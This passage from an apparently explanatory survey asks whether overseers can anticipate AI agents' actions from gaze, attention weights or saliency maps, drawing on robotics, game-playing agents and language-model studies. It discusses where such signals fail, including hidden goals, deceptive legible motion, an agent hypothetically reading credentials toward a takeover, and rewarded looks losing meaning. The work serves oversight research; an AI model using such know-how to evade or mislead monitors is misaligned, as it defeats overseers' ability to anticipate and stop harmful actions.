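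In the first experiment, the players had to tell 5 coins from 15 and a sphere from a cube, and all 16 got both right. The 100 observers matched the videos to the rounds 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Croom and colleagues then made the players' task harder, and only 4 of 18 got both rounds right. Observers were still right 66% of the time. They did better than chance even with players who had got both answers wrong, so the players' attempts revealed what they were trying to find out even when they failed.

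But coins and a single solid object move differently in a box, so observers might have been responding to the contents. In the next experiment, the researchers put the same 20 small cubes in the box for both rounds and didn't tell the players. Observers were 64% accurate, as was a new group who received only two sentences of explanation. Players often shook the box up and down to count and tilted it from side to side to learn the shape.

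In a final experiment, Croom and colleagues asked observers why the people in the videos were shaking boxes, and 75% said those people were trying to find something out.

These observers recognised what somebody wanted to know. They did not have to work out what the person would do with the answer, which is what matters to an overseer. They could also compare both videos, and they still got more than a third of the pairs wrong when the contents were identical. Outside the experiment, it may not be obvious that an action is a look. *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) gives the example of pressing on a door, which a person might do to open it or just to see whether it is locked.

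### Twenty games of Ticket to Ride

*Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that combines gaze with planning, which was tested on the board game Ticket to Ride. Players claim railway routes between neighbouring cities on a map of North America. Each player holds secret tickets that name pairs of cities to connect, and loses points for failing to connect them. Only one player can claim each route, so a player who guesses a rival's ticket can block the rival by claiming a route they need.

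Twenty pairs of people played a computer version in separate rooms. In the games the researchers analysed, one player could see a live map of where the other was looking. The other player knew that an eye tracker was running but not that the opponent could see the map. The system tried to predict what the player being watched would do.

It starts with the gaze. Each route on the map is a target area, and a look counts if it lasts at least 60 milliseconds. The system gives each route a score:

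score = log(0.8 × total looking time + 0.2 × number of looks × 60 ms)

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities, which the system uses as its prior. These probabilities replace P(looks | goal) and P(goal) together, so the system doesn't have to estimate how common each goal is, but it also doesn't lower a goal's probability for being rare.

The logarithm makes these probabilities more even. Suppose a player looks at one route ten times for a total of 4,000 milliseconds, and at another twice for a total of 400. The scores are about 8.1 and 5.8, so if these were the only two routes, their probabilities would be 58% and 42%, despite the tenfold difference in looking time. Singh and colleagues chose the logarithm because players change their minds, and without it a new plan would take a long time to score as high as an old one.

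The system then plans using only the routes the player has looked at. For each pair of cities the player might be trying to connect, it generates four paths with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Two paths include the routes the player has already claimed, and two ideal paths ignore those claims. One path of each kind minimises distance, and the other minimises the number of moves. The system counts how many routes the paths with claims share with the ideal paths. A large overlap means the player's claims fit that pair of cities well. This count replaces Ramírez and Geffner's cost difference because players can claim the pieces of a path in any order.

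Finally, the system multiplies the two results and ranks the routes. Singh and colleagues give the example of a player who has gone from Santa Fe to Denver. Oklahoma City is an unlikely destination, because the player could have taken a more direct route there. But Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg are equally far from Denver, so the system can't rank one above another from the claims alone. If the player has been looking at the route between Helena and Seattle, the system ranks Seattle above the other two.

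The top-ranked route was right 55% of the time with gaze and 23% without. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers describe this as predicting the player's next move. They are more careful in the paper, where the aim was to predict several moves ahead and they scored the system's guesses against the routes the player claimed. The top guesses covered 37% of those routes with gaze and 16% without. When the system could name ten of the 79 possible routes, its accuracy was 71% with gaze and 47% without. Gaze improved this accuracy in 16 of the 20 games, made no difference in three and lowered it in one.

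Correct predictions also came earlier with gaze, on average 327 seconds before the move, compared with 233 seconds without it, in games that lasted about 21 minutes. That is much longer than the second or two of warning in the sandwich experiment, but this game is slow, and players often have to collect cards before they can claim a route. Like the sandwich figure, these averages can only be calculated in hindsight, because they include only the predictions that turned out to be correct.

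In the game where gaze made the predictions worse, the players were blocking each other. Blocking was not on the system's list of goals, so it had to interpret every look and every claim as part of a plan to connect two cities. Any method of this kind divides 100% of the probability among the goals its designers thought to include.

The same group's follow-up, *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* (2020), used 40 players and added a version that relied on gaze alone. The combined system predicted both single routes and final destinations better than gaze or actions alone, so each kind of evidence contributed something the other lacked, at least in this game. The combined system kept a smaller advantage when players tried to mislead it with their eyes. Predictions again came about 90 seconds earlier with gaze than without.

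### How much behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited data on what an agent has done may not settle what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how well an observer can predict an agent that moves from a familiar setting to a new one. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and always picks the decision it expects to score best. They also assume that this model is right about what the agent's decisions do in the familiar setting, a property they call grounding. The observer can see the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting scores.

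Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which takes one of two levels, also affects how patients do. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients are at level 1. Then the AI has to treat patients who are all taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Which treatment will it choose?

Among the 40% who were at level 1 anyway, A worked for everyone and B for half. This contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A's average lead over all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at level 1. The AI might believe that A would cure all of them and B none, or the reverse, and both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen. So the AI's preference for A over B could be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI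 prefers.

In this simple case, the observer can rule out a treatment only if its known disadvantage is bigger than the share of patients never seen under the new condition. Here the disadvantage is 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6, so the treatment can't be ruled out. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains. Even weak predictability would be valuable if the decision ruled out was the dangerous one. Seeing the agent in several different settings narrows the range. But an observer who knows that something about the setting has changed, and not how, can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

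Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder still. If the AI's model is only approximately right about the familiar setting, the lower end of the range drops from −0.4 to −0.55 in one calculation. The AI might also be pursuing its own idea of health instead of the recorded one. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when the record shows a healthy patient, the lower end is −0.64. If nothing connects them, it is −1, the worst possible value, and the observer has learned nothing. An overseer worried about hidden goals would most want to rule out this last case.

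Ramírez and Geffner infer the agent's goal by assuming that the observer and the agent agree about how the world works. Bellot and colleagues start from a known goal and ask what the agent might believe. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also concludes that observing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its model of the world. An overseer may know neither the goal nor the beliefs. For example, a coding agent that opens a credentials file might be planning a takeover, or it might wrongly believe that an expired password is making the test fail.

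In the medical example, the AI receives its information and doesn't choose what to look at. If it could ask for trial results from patients on the second drug, and did, the observer would learn that it wasn't yet sure which treatment was better, since the results would otherwise be useless to it. The observer could also read the same results, and so have a much better idea of what the AI believed when it made its choice.

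## Robots that turn their cameras before they reach

Most tests of robot arms use a fixed camera that shows the whole table, so the robot has no gaze for an observer to follow. Recently, several groups have mounted the camera on a neck that the robot controls. They usually train the robot by imitation learning, in which a person operates it and a neural network learns to produce the same movements from the same camera images. The recordings include the person's head movements, so the network learns where to point the camera as well as how to move the hands.

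In *TAVIS*, Spigler (2026) tested whether robots taught this way also learn to look at an object before they pick it up. The robots are simulations of two real humanoid torsos, Fourier Intelligence's GR1T2 and Pollen Robotics' Reachy2. Each has two arms, a camera in its head and another on each wrist.

### Five things to find out

The operators wore a virtual-reality headset showing the view from the robot's head camera. The robot's neck turned when they turned their heads, and they moved its arms with two hand controllers. A marker in the middle of the display kept their eyes still, so they had to turn their heads to look at something. They recorded about 2,200 episodes.

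In five of the eight tasks, the robot has to gather information with its head camera. The table shows how GR1T2 did on these tasks using a version of π0 further trained on the operators' recordings. π0 is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The last two columns show how often the target was the object nearest the camera's line of sight when the head settled, and how often this would happen by chance.

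| What the robot has to find out | Success with moving camera | Success with fixed camera | Target nearest line of sight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects a coloured card points to | 88% | 59% | 93% | 33% |
| When a red light turns green | 66% | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| Where the red cube is among five objects | 42% | 32% | 57% | 20% |
| Which of five objects the instruction names | 23% | 14% | 86% | 20% |
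| Where on three shelves the named object is | 18% | 0% | 91% | 20% |

The moving camera helped most in the card task, where the robot has to look at one object to learn which other object to pick up. It appears to have hurt performance in the light task, but that result reversed when Spigler retrained the model, so it is probably weak evidence about the effect of moving the camera.

In the other three tasks, the robot has to use its wrist cameras to find an object hidden from the head camera, for example inside a box open on only one side. This would make it harder for an observer to tell looking from reaching, because the robot looks by moving its hand towards the place where it may then grasp something. Spigler measured how far looking precedes grasping for the head camera, but not for the wrist cameras.

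### The head arrives first

The measure is called GALT, for gaze-action lead time:

GALT = time the grasp is complete − time the head reaches its last fixation before the grasp

A positive number means the robot looked first. Spigler's program calculates both times from the commands sent to the neck, arms and gripper. It finds when the gripper last opened or closed, then searches back for a period when the neck was almost still. The method needs no information from the simulator, so it would also work on a real robot.

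The head led the grasp by roughly two to three seconds. On both robots, the median lead was within about 0.18 seconds of the median in the human operators' recordings, except on the shelves, where the difference was about 0.45 seconds. For GR1T2, the median was 2.65 seconds, compared with 2.57 for the operators, and two retrained versions of the model had medians of 2.50 and 2.60.

These figures depend on when the head counts as having arrived, which by default is once it is within about 3 degrees of its final position. Halving or doubling that tolerance produced median leads of about 1.5 to 3 seconds, depending on the task and the model, but under every setting Spigler tried, at least three quarters of the measured leads lasted a second or more.

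The head could also settle early without pointing at anything useful, so Spigler used the simulator to find out what the camera was facing in 188 successful episodes. The line of sight was a median of 52 degrees away from the target at the start of an episode and 7.5 degrees away when the head settled. The target was the object nearest to that settled line in 81% of episodes, compared with 34% by chance. An observer who guessed the nearest object would do very well in the card task but would be wrong about the cube 43% of the time.

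Such an observer would also have to know when the head had settled for the last time before the grasp. Spigler's program can work backwards from the grasp, but a live observer would see the head stop repeatedly, and the trained robots stop more often than people do. In the human recordings, the head moved about three times per episode, by 34 to 37 degrees each time. On the same tasks, π0's head moved 12 to 14 times, by about 12 degrees each time, and travelled about one and a half times as far in total.

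Most of this jerkiness seems to come from the model generating movements in batches. The robot carries out eight steps of movement (0.4 seconds) before the model processes new images and computes the next batch. Depending on the task and model, between 37% and 72% of head movements began on the same one of the eight steps. If head movements were independent of this cycle, about 12.5% would begin on each step. A small jerk of the robot's head may therefore mean only that a new batch has begun.

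### Why these seconds are not human seconds

The two and a half seconds include the whole reach, because GALT ends when the gripper has closed, so they aren't directly comparable to the half-second by which the tea-makers' eyes led their hands. That half-second ended when the hand began to move. Spigler chose the gripper's closing as the endpoint because an observer could in principle still step in before contact. An overseer who needed to stop the arm from moving at all would have less time, and GALT doesn't measure how much less.

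People normally glance at things with their eyes, which move much faster than their heads, but the marker prevented the operators from doing this. Before each recording, the operators also scanned the scene and returned to a neutral position. They presumably already knew where many of the objects were when the episode began, so some of the looks they recorded may have been for the benefit of the robot, which gets no preview and has to search for itself.

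Spigler warns against comparing GALT with eye-tracking figures for similar reasons. But the comparison with the operators does show that a robot can learn by imitation when to look as well as where, without anyone programming it to look first.

### The attempts with no score

GALT covers only successful attempts. For GR1T2, that left 216 usable leads from 480 attempts. In the other attempts, the robot might have looked at the right object and fumbled the grasp, or looked at one object and reached for another. An observer who relied on the robot's gaze would have predicted its reach correctly in the first case and incorrectly in the second.

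The robots failed far more often when they started from an unfamiliar position. Spigler shifted their hands and necks at random, with standard deviations of 10 centimetres and 10 degrees. With the moving camera, average success across both robots on the five head tasks fell from 43% to 6.6%. GR1T2 succeeded in only 9 of 480 attempts, too few to establish whether its head still led its hands. The disturbance was severe by design, and some starting positions were physically awkward. But an overseer would most need a warning in unfamiliar situations, and there is almost no evidence about whether a robot's gaze would provide one.

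### Moving the look to see if the hand follows

Even if a robot's camera reliably turns before the robot reaches, that doesn't show that the robot uses what it sees. A network that copies people might copy a glance only because it was in the recordings. In a small example from TAVIS, robots trained with the fixed camera never moved their heads, but they still copied the brief pause that the operators had used for looking before they reached.

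An intervention test changes what the robot attends to, or part of its internal state, and checks whether the action changes too. *GazeVLA* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a model that first predicts where a person would look and then computes its movements. The model learned from first-person videos with recordings of people's gaze and hands, then from a smaller set of demonstrations for each task. The predicted gaze is a point in the image and doesn't move the camera.

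In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to put all the fruit on a table into a container, and the instruction doesn't specify which piece to take first. When the researchers moved the predicted gaze point from one fruit to another, the robot grasped the fruit at the new point. They show this with examples and don't say how many times they tried it.

The robot collected all the fruit in 65% of trials, whether it predicted the gaze points itself or a person wearing eye-tracking glasses supplied them. Success fell to 50% when a separate vision-language model chose the points, and to 40% with gaze prediction switched off. Random points did worse than no gaze prediction, with a 25% success rate.

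The robot's movements were bound to depend somewhat on its gaze point, because the designers made that point an input to them. But the robot sometimes succeeded with random points, so it didn't have to follow every one. Li and colleagues found that they could adjust how closely it followed the points by changing the weights in its training objective. A robot that follows its gaze point less closely recovers better from looking in the wrong place, but an observer learns less from seeing the point.

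The gaze point also gives very little notice of the movement commands, because the model produces both within about 44 milliseconds. An overseer who could read the gaze point would gain time mainly because the arm takes time to move.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, worked in the opposite direction. Instead of moving the gaze and watching the action, they asked which parts of the image the action already depended on. They started with a trained robot model, hid one camera's view or blurred a small patch of the image, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the movement that a human demonstrator had made:

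relevance of a region = prediction error with the region hidden − prediction error with the full image

The more the prediction worsens when a region of the image is blurred, the more relevant that region is. Blurring the hole that a hose has to enter might make the prediction much worse, for example, while blurring the wall might change nothing. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network to predict these relevance scores from the ordinary image, then retrained the robot to attend to the regions that scored highly. On four precision tasks, such as pushing a 4.6-millimetre hose into a 5-millimetre hole, the success rate rose from 77% to 91.5%.

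One advantage for an observer is that the method doesn't rely on the robot's own gaze. The original model placed only 16% of its attention on regions that people marked as relevant, though it already succeeded most of the time. But the scores are based on comparing the model's prediction with a known correct movement, which an observer wouldn't have in a new situation. The observer could instead check whether hiding a region changes the movement the model was about to make.

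Zhu and colleagues caution against reading the scores as strong causal effects. A blurred patch makes the image unlike anything in training, and this alone might change the model's output. A region can also score low because another camera shows the same thing. An overseer could therefore be wrong to conclude from a low score that the robot's plan doesn't involve the object there.

### A crosshair where a person would look

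In GazeVLA, human gaze worked as well as the model's own predictions, possibly because people look at where something is about to happen. *Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how early people do this while operating a robot. These operators wore a headset with an eye tracker, so they could look around with their eyes.

In one task, the operator had to make the robot catch a ping-pong ball rolling down a slope. On average, the operator's gaze settled near a spot in the ball's path 949 milliseconds before the robot's arm began to move, and the ball reached that spot about 541 milliseconds after the arm started. The operator was therefore looking there about a second and a half before the ball arrived.

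This interval ends when the arm begins to move, so it is a better guide than GALT to how much time an overseer would have to intervene before the arm moves. It was measured in 181 of 200 recordings. In the other 19, the operator was already looking at the spot when the recording began, so the length of the look was unknown.

In a longer task, clearing a table, the operators' gaze settled on the next object a median of 1,667 milliseconds before the gripper closed. It settled on the place where the object would go 933 milliseconds before the gripper opened. The first figure, like GALT, can include time spent guiding the hand during the reach.

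Zhou and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the operator's gaze and drew a crosshair at that point on the robot's camera image. Average success on six tasks rose from 26.3% to 56%. With the ball, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts with a crosshair at the predicted gaze, 14% with no crosshair, and 12% with a crosshair on the ball's current position. It succeeded in 38% with a crosshair where a simple motion formula predicted the ball would be about half a second later. Some information about the future evidently helped, but with 50 attempts per version, the gap between 52% and 38% could be luck.

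The researchers also tested a bowl-stacking robot without the crosshair it had been trained with, and its success rate fell from 72% to 58%. That is seven fewer successes in 50 attempts, which is only weak evidence that the robot depended on the crosshair from moment to moment. The timings are for people, and a robot that follows a predicted human gaze may act with a different delay.

### Movement that is meant to be understood

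These looks all help an observer by accident, but roboticists have also designed robots to reveal their goals on purpose. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion.

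Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two objects that stand close together. A direct reach is predictable, but for much of the way it could be heading for either object. If the hand swings out to the right first, an observer can rule out the left-hand object sooner. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* shows a robot doing this and notes that Disney animators also exaggerate movements. The swing makes the robot's path longer and less predictable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that making a motion predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early.

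To plan legible motion, the robot needs a model of what its observer will infer. The models in this work assume that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently, much as Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes an efficient agent. The planner then searches for a path that makes the robot's actual goal easy to distinguish from the alternatives.

In studies by Dragan and Srinivasa (*Generating Legible Motion*, 2013), exaggerating a robot's path helped people understand the robot only while the path stayed within a certain distance of what they expected. Beyond that, they found the motion confusing and became less sure of the goal.

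Designers could treat looking in the same way and train a robot to face its target early and for longer. Spigler justifies GALT partly by its value to bystanders but sees a danger in using it as a reward. Any jerk of the head before a grasp might raise the score, even if the robot saw nothing useful. Rewarding the look itself gives the robot a reason to look even when it doesn't need to see anything, so an observer learns less from the look. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also extends the mathematics of legibility to deception.

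### Looking because it pays

We would have a stronger reason to expect useful looks from future robots if they learned to look without copying anybody. But Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* that standard ways of training robots don't readily produce behaviour that gathers missing information. Their method gives the robot extra sensors during training to help it learn.

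Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering the question in *Eye, Robot*. They built a mechanical eyeball that swivels at the base of a robot arm. Human operators demonstrated tasks with the arm while a 360-degree camera filmed the scene. The researchers had no recordings of where anyone looked, but they could use the footage to reconstruct what the eyeball would have seen at any angle.

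The hand learned by imitation, predicting the operator's next second of movement from the eyeball's view. The eyeball used reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. Its reward was higher the closer the hand's predicted path came to the operator's real one, which favored views containing the information needed for that prediction.

In one task, the robot had to put a towel in a bucket, and sometimes neither was in view at the start. The eye learned to sweep back and forth until it found the towel, then switched to the bucket during the grasp. In another task, someone moved a shelf while the robot was carrying an eraser to it, and the eye followed the shelf independently of the arm. The eye moved on to the next object much as people's eyes do, although nobody had rewarded it for looking ahead.

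The eye didn't quite learn to look from reward alone, because the hand copied people and the eye's reward depended on matching them. The researchers also began by rewarding the eye for finding objects. When they left that stage out, the eye still learned to search over long distances, though the robot became worse at grasping. So at least the searching can come from the demands of the task.

Kerr and colleagues didn't measure how far the eye led the hand. At the start of each test, they held the hand still for two seconds to give the eye time to search, so any lead on the first object was partly a result of that delay. The eye's switch to the bucket is better evidence of a lead, because it happened while the hand was free to move.

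The robot also learned a habit that would mislead an observer. Sometimes it looked left, saw no towel there, and then reached for an average spot on the right without looking there first. Kerr and colleagues call this blind grasping and attribute it to a shortage of demonstrations near the edges of the table. The look to the left did influence the reach, but an observer who assumed that the hand goes where the eye has just been would have expected the robot to reach left.

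## Attention weights inside a network

An observer can watch a robot turn its camera. A program that plays a video game usually receives the whole screen at once, so an observer has to look inside its network to find out which part it is using. Attention weights seem ideal for this because they set how much each part of the input contributes to a computation. For example, an agent might put a lot of weight on the left of the screen just before it steers left.

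The most encouraging evidence is fairly old. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott, Zoran and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on 57 Atari games. They designed the agents so that nearly everything an agent learned about the screen had to pass through attention weights, which the researchers could overlay on the game.

### A game player that sees only through its attention

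One part of the network turns each frame of the game into a grid of 27 by 20 cells. Each cell has a key, a value, and some numbers that encode its position. Another part of the network chooses the moves. At each step, it sends out four queries and receives four weighted sums of the cells' values, one for each query, rather than the grid itself. The only other information it has is its memory, its own queries, and a record of the last action and reward.

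This makes attention a bottleneck. An agent that spread its weights evenly would get back an average of the whole screen, so it has to concentrate them on whatever it needs. It can find the ghosts by matching the contents of cells and reading off their positions, or find out what is in the top left corner by matching the position and reading off the contents.

The queries depend only on the agent's memory of earlier steps, not on the current frame, so what the agent looks for can reflect its plan. Basing the queries on memory also seems to help the agent play. When Mott and colleagues trained a version with fixed queries on seven games, the median score fell from 541% to 275%, on a scale where a human player scores 100%. Fixed queries did better only on Seaquest, a submarine game, because its enemies arrive in a regular pattern.

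The bottleneck didn't hurt the agents' performance. Their median score across all the games was 407%, compared with 285% for a deeper network without the bottleneck.

### Paths, trip wires and a fish

Ms Pacman and Alien take place in mazes seen from above, so a corridor on the screen is a route the player could take. In both games, Mott and colleagues saw bands of attention extend from the player's character along the corridors. If a ghost was on one route, the attention moved to another or the agent went a different way. This looks very much like anticipatory attention, because the weights are on a corridor before the character enters it.

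In other games, the agents seemed to set up what the researchers call trip wires. In Space Invaders, a spot of attention on each side of the ship moved with it, and when a bullet crossed one of these spots, the agent dodged the other way. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the attention first spread around the ball and then narrowed to a point on its path. Once the ball crossed that point, the agent moved the paddle towards it. An observer who could see the trip wires would know roughly what would trigger the next move.

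To test whether the agent reacted to what it attended to, the researchers pasted an extra fish into the game picture in Seaquest. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happened in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The shot couldn't destroy the fish because it existed only in the picture. The agent then turned back and fired again, which a player following a memorised routine would not have done.

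This test changed the picture and did not directly alter the weights. But the fish could influence the choice of move only through the weighted sums, so the attention must have carried the information. In four games, Mott and colleagues also set every weight smaller than a tenth of the largest to zero, and the agents played about as well as before. The bright areas in their pictures therefore seem to hold most of the information the agents used.

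None of this shows that an observer could have predicted the moves. Mott and colleagues illustrate the path scanning with pictures and videos but didn't count how often the agent went down the path with the most attention. If an agent scans three corridors, an observer still has to guess which one it will choose.

Their follow-up analysis raises another problem. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come. Training uses the estimate, but the agent doesn't need it to choose a move. When the researchers blurred small patches of a Ms Pacman frame, the attention reaching furthest ahead along the paths mainly affected the estimate. The choice of move depended more on the area near the character. So the attention pattern that most resembles a plan may be a better guide to how well the agent expects to do than to where it will go next.

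### Testing the stories people tell about pictures

A saliency map shows which pixels mattered to a network's output. Researchers can make one for almost any network, with or without attention weights, for instance by blurring one patch of the image at a time and measuring how much the output changes. People then look at the bright patches and explain what the agent is trying to do.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims of this kind about game-playing agents. Only three came with any further experiment. The untested claims include the path-scanning explanation in Ms Pacman.

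They then tested three such stories in versions of Breakout and Amidar where they could rearrange the objects. They used ordinary agents without an attention bottleneck.

When a saliency map of an agent playing Breakout lit up at a tunnel through the bricks, the agent was responding to something about that part of the screen, where the tunnel happened to be. Good players dig a tunnel so that the ball bounces around behind the wall, and the obvious explanation was that the agent had learned to aim for it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole wall sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had been aiming for the tunnel, the bright patch should have moved with it and stayed about as bright. Instead, the patch faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern.

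Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers tampered with the display by resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's play got worse by different amounts, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score over time hardly changed. The map would have looked much the same to an overseer whether the agent was playing well or about to die.

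The last hypothesis was that enemies became brighter as they came closer because the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. The researchers had formed this impression themselves from watching the game. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance and its brightness were almost unrelated. Moving the enemies closer or further away also barely changed their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting explanations but bad for confirming them. They didn't test Mott's agents, whose attention weights restrict what information the agents can use, whereas a saliency map only estimates afterwards what mattered. But in both cases researchers watch a few clips and describe a strategy, and that method failed all three times Atrey and colleagues checked it.

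### Checking attention against behaviour

More recent work has taken this criticism seriously. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the saliency on each object, follow each object's share through training, and then test whether it matches what the agent does. (They call these shares attention, though they calculate them from saliency maps.)

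Researchers compared four learning methods in Breakout. Agents trained with two of them ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the first group failed almost completely, while the second played as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks, which got little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

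They also built a version of Pong with two balls. In each agent's 100 trials, it could go for either ball but not both, and agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. Some agents had never earned anything from the second ball, but they still gave it some attention and sometimes played it.

This is much better evidence than a few suggestive clips, and the Pong test even involves a choice between two targets. But the attention shares are averages over a fixed set of 50 frames, so they describe an agent's habits. An overseer could learn from them that an agent is prone to chase the wrong ball, but not that it is about to do so.

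### A large weight can contribute almost nothing

Even weights that the network uses can mislead someone who reads them directly. Each part of the input contributes its weight multiplied by its value to the result, but the display shows only the weight. For example, an item with a weight of 0.9 and a value of size 0.01 contributes 0.009, while an item with a weight of 0.1 and a value of size 2 contributes 0.2, about 22 times as much.

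Language models often put large weights on tokens that carry little information. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The sink is usually the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. An attention head is one of the attention computations that a layer performs in parallel. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports strong sinks in 80% of the heads of LLaMA 3.1 405B.

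This happens partly because softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. The first token is a harmless place for it because its value tends to be very small. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an analysis of language models that revise a whole passage at once, the sink moved from step to step but always had the smallest value of any token. A head that puts its weight on the sink is in effect switched off. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that this is useful because it keeps a deep network from mixing its tokens until they all look alike.

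Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, came across an attention sink while measuring how attention fades with distance in a small LLaMA model. The weight fell steadily with distance, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens back to more than three and a half times its level at five tokens. In their set-up, that position coincided with the first token, whose content was unremarkable.

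It isn't entirely safe for an observer to ignore the first token and read only the rest. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that removing the token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink carries information about the input as a whole. In models that also process images, sinks also appear on background patches, so an observer can't always know in advance which positions to skip.

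One proposal is to change the formula so that a head can give no weight to anything. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* credits it to Miller, who suggested in 2023 adding a constant to the bottom of the softmax fraction:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Here sᵢ is the score for item i. If three items all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.33, as if they all mattered. The altered formula gives each about 0.007, so an observer can see that the head is attending to almost nothing.

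### Where the information came from

In a network with many layers, it is also hard to tell what information an attention weight applies to. Each layer moves information between positions, so by the tenth layer a word's position holds a mixture of information from the earlier layers.

Suppose a sentence contains the word "password" followed by a comma. In an early layer, the comma's position draws 70% of its new content from "password". A later layer then puts a weight of 0.8 on the comma and 0.1 on "password". Taking the early layer into account, and assuming the values are all the same size, the share that comes from "password" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1, or 66%. Someone reading only the later weights would think the model was mainly using the punctuation.

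Commas may store summaries of their clauses. When Dangal and Shakya inserted extra commas roughly at clause boundaries, the models' predictions got worse more slowly over distances of 40 to 80 tokens. Inserting random words didn't help in the same way, but those words also went in at random places, so position may account for some of the commas' benefit. If a comma does store a summary, a model can use the clause without putting any attention weight on the words in it.

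Memory can also break the link between where an agent looks and what it plans to do, because an agent that learns where things are during ordinary training has less need to look at them. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated human arm, with 26 muscles, to press one of four buttons depending on the colour of a screen. The agent looked at the screen but hardly needed to look at the buttons, because they never moved and it could reach them by the feel of its own joints. An observer might not have seen it look at the red button before the arm moved towards it. When the researchers trained agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, attention to the buttons rose, but those agents performed far worse, so the extra attention doesn't mean that they had mastered the harder task.

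### Is attention an explanation?

In 2019, natural language processing researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a network's decisions at all. The networks they studied were small by present standards. Each processed a text word by word in both directions, combined the results with a single layer of attention, and output an answer, such as whether a film review was positive.

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain an answer, they should be high for words that matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different answer.

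To test the first idea, they removed each word in turn and recorded how much the answer changed. They also calculated how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each word. They then ranked the words by each measure and compared these rankings with the ranking by attention weight, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The agreement between attention and sensitivity was about 0.37 for film reviews but only about 0.1 for messages about hockey and baseball. When they repeated this with a simpler network that processed every word separately before applying attention, both figures rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because attention in the first network acted on positions that already contained information from other words.

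For the second idea, they shuffled the weights among the words at random. The answer often barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the answer almost the same. In one negative review, the network's attention had been on the word "waste". With the attention moved to "was", the network still classified the review as negative with equal confidence.

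One exception was when a network correctly recognised diabetes from hospital notes. A few words clearly indicated the diagnosis, and moving the weight off them changed the answer. Attention weights might also be more useful than the overall results suggest to an overseer looking for something equally specific, such as the name of a password file.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but not the argument from alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Replacing those weights by hand for each review shows, unsurprisingly, that many sets of weights can combine 179 words into the same single number, but it doesn't show that the network would ever have produced those sets. Jain and Wallace had conceded this in their own discussion.

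Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed attention. They gave every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. On news articles the score was 0.96 either way. Shuffling the weights would not matter in a network that performs equally well without attention, so they dropped the news data from the rest of the study. For diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.71.

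They also retrained the same networks from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. In some cases the weights varied a good deal, which made the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found look less remarkable.

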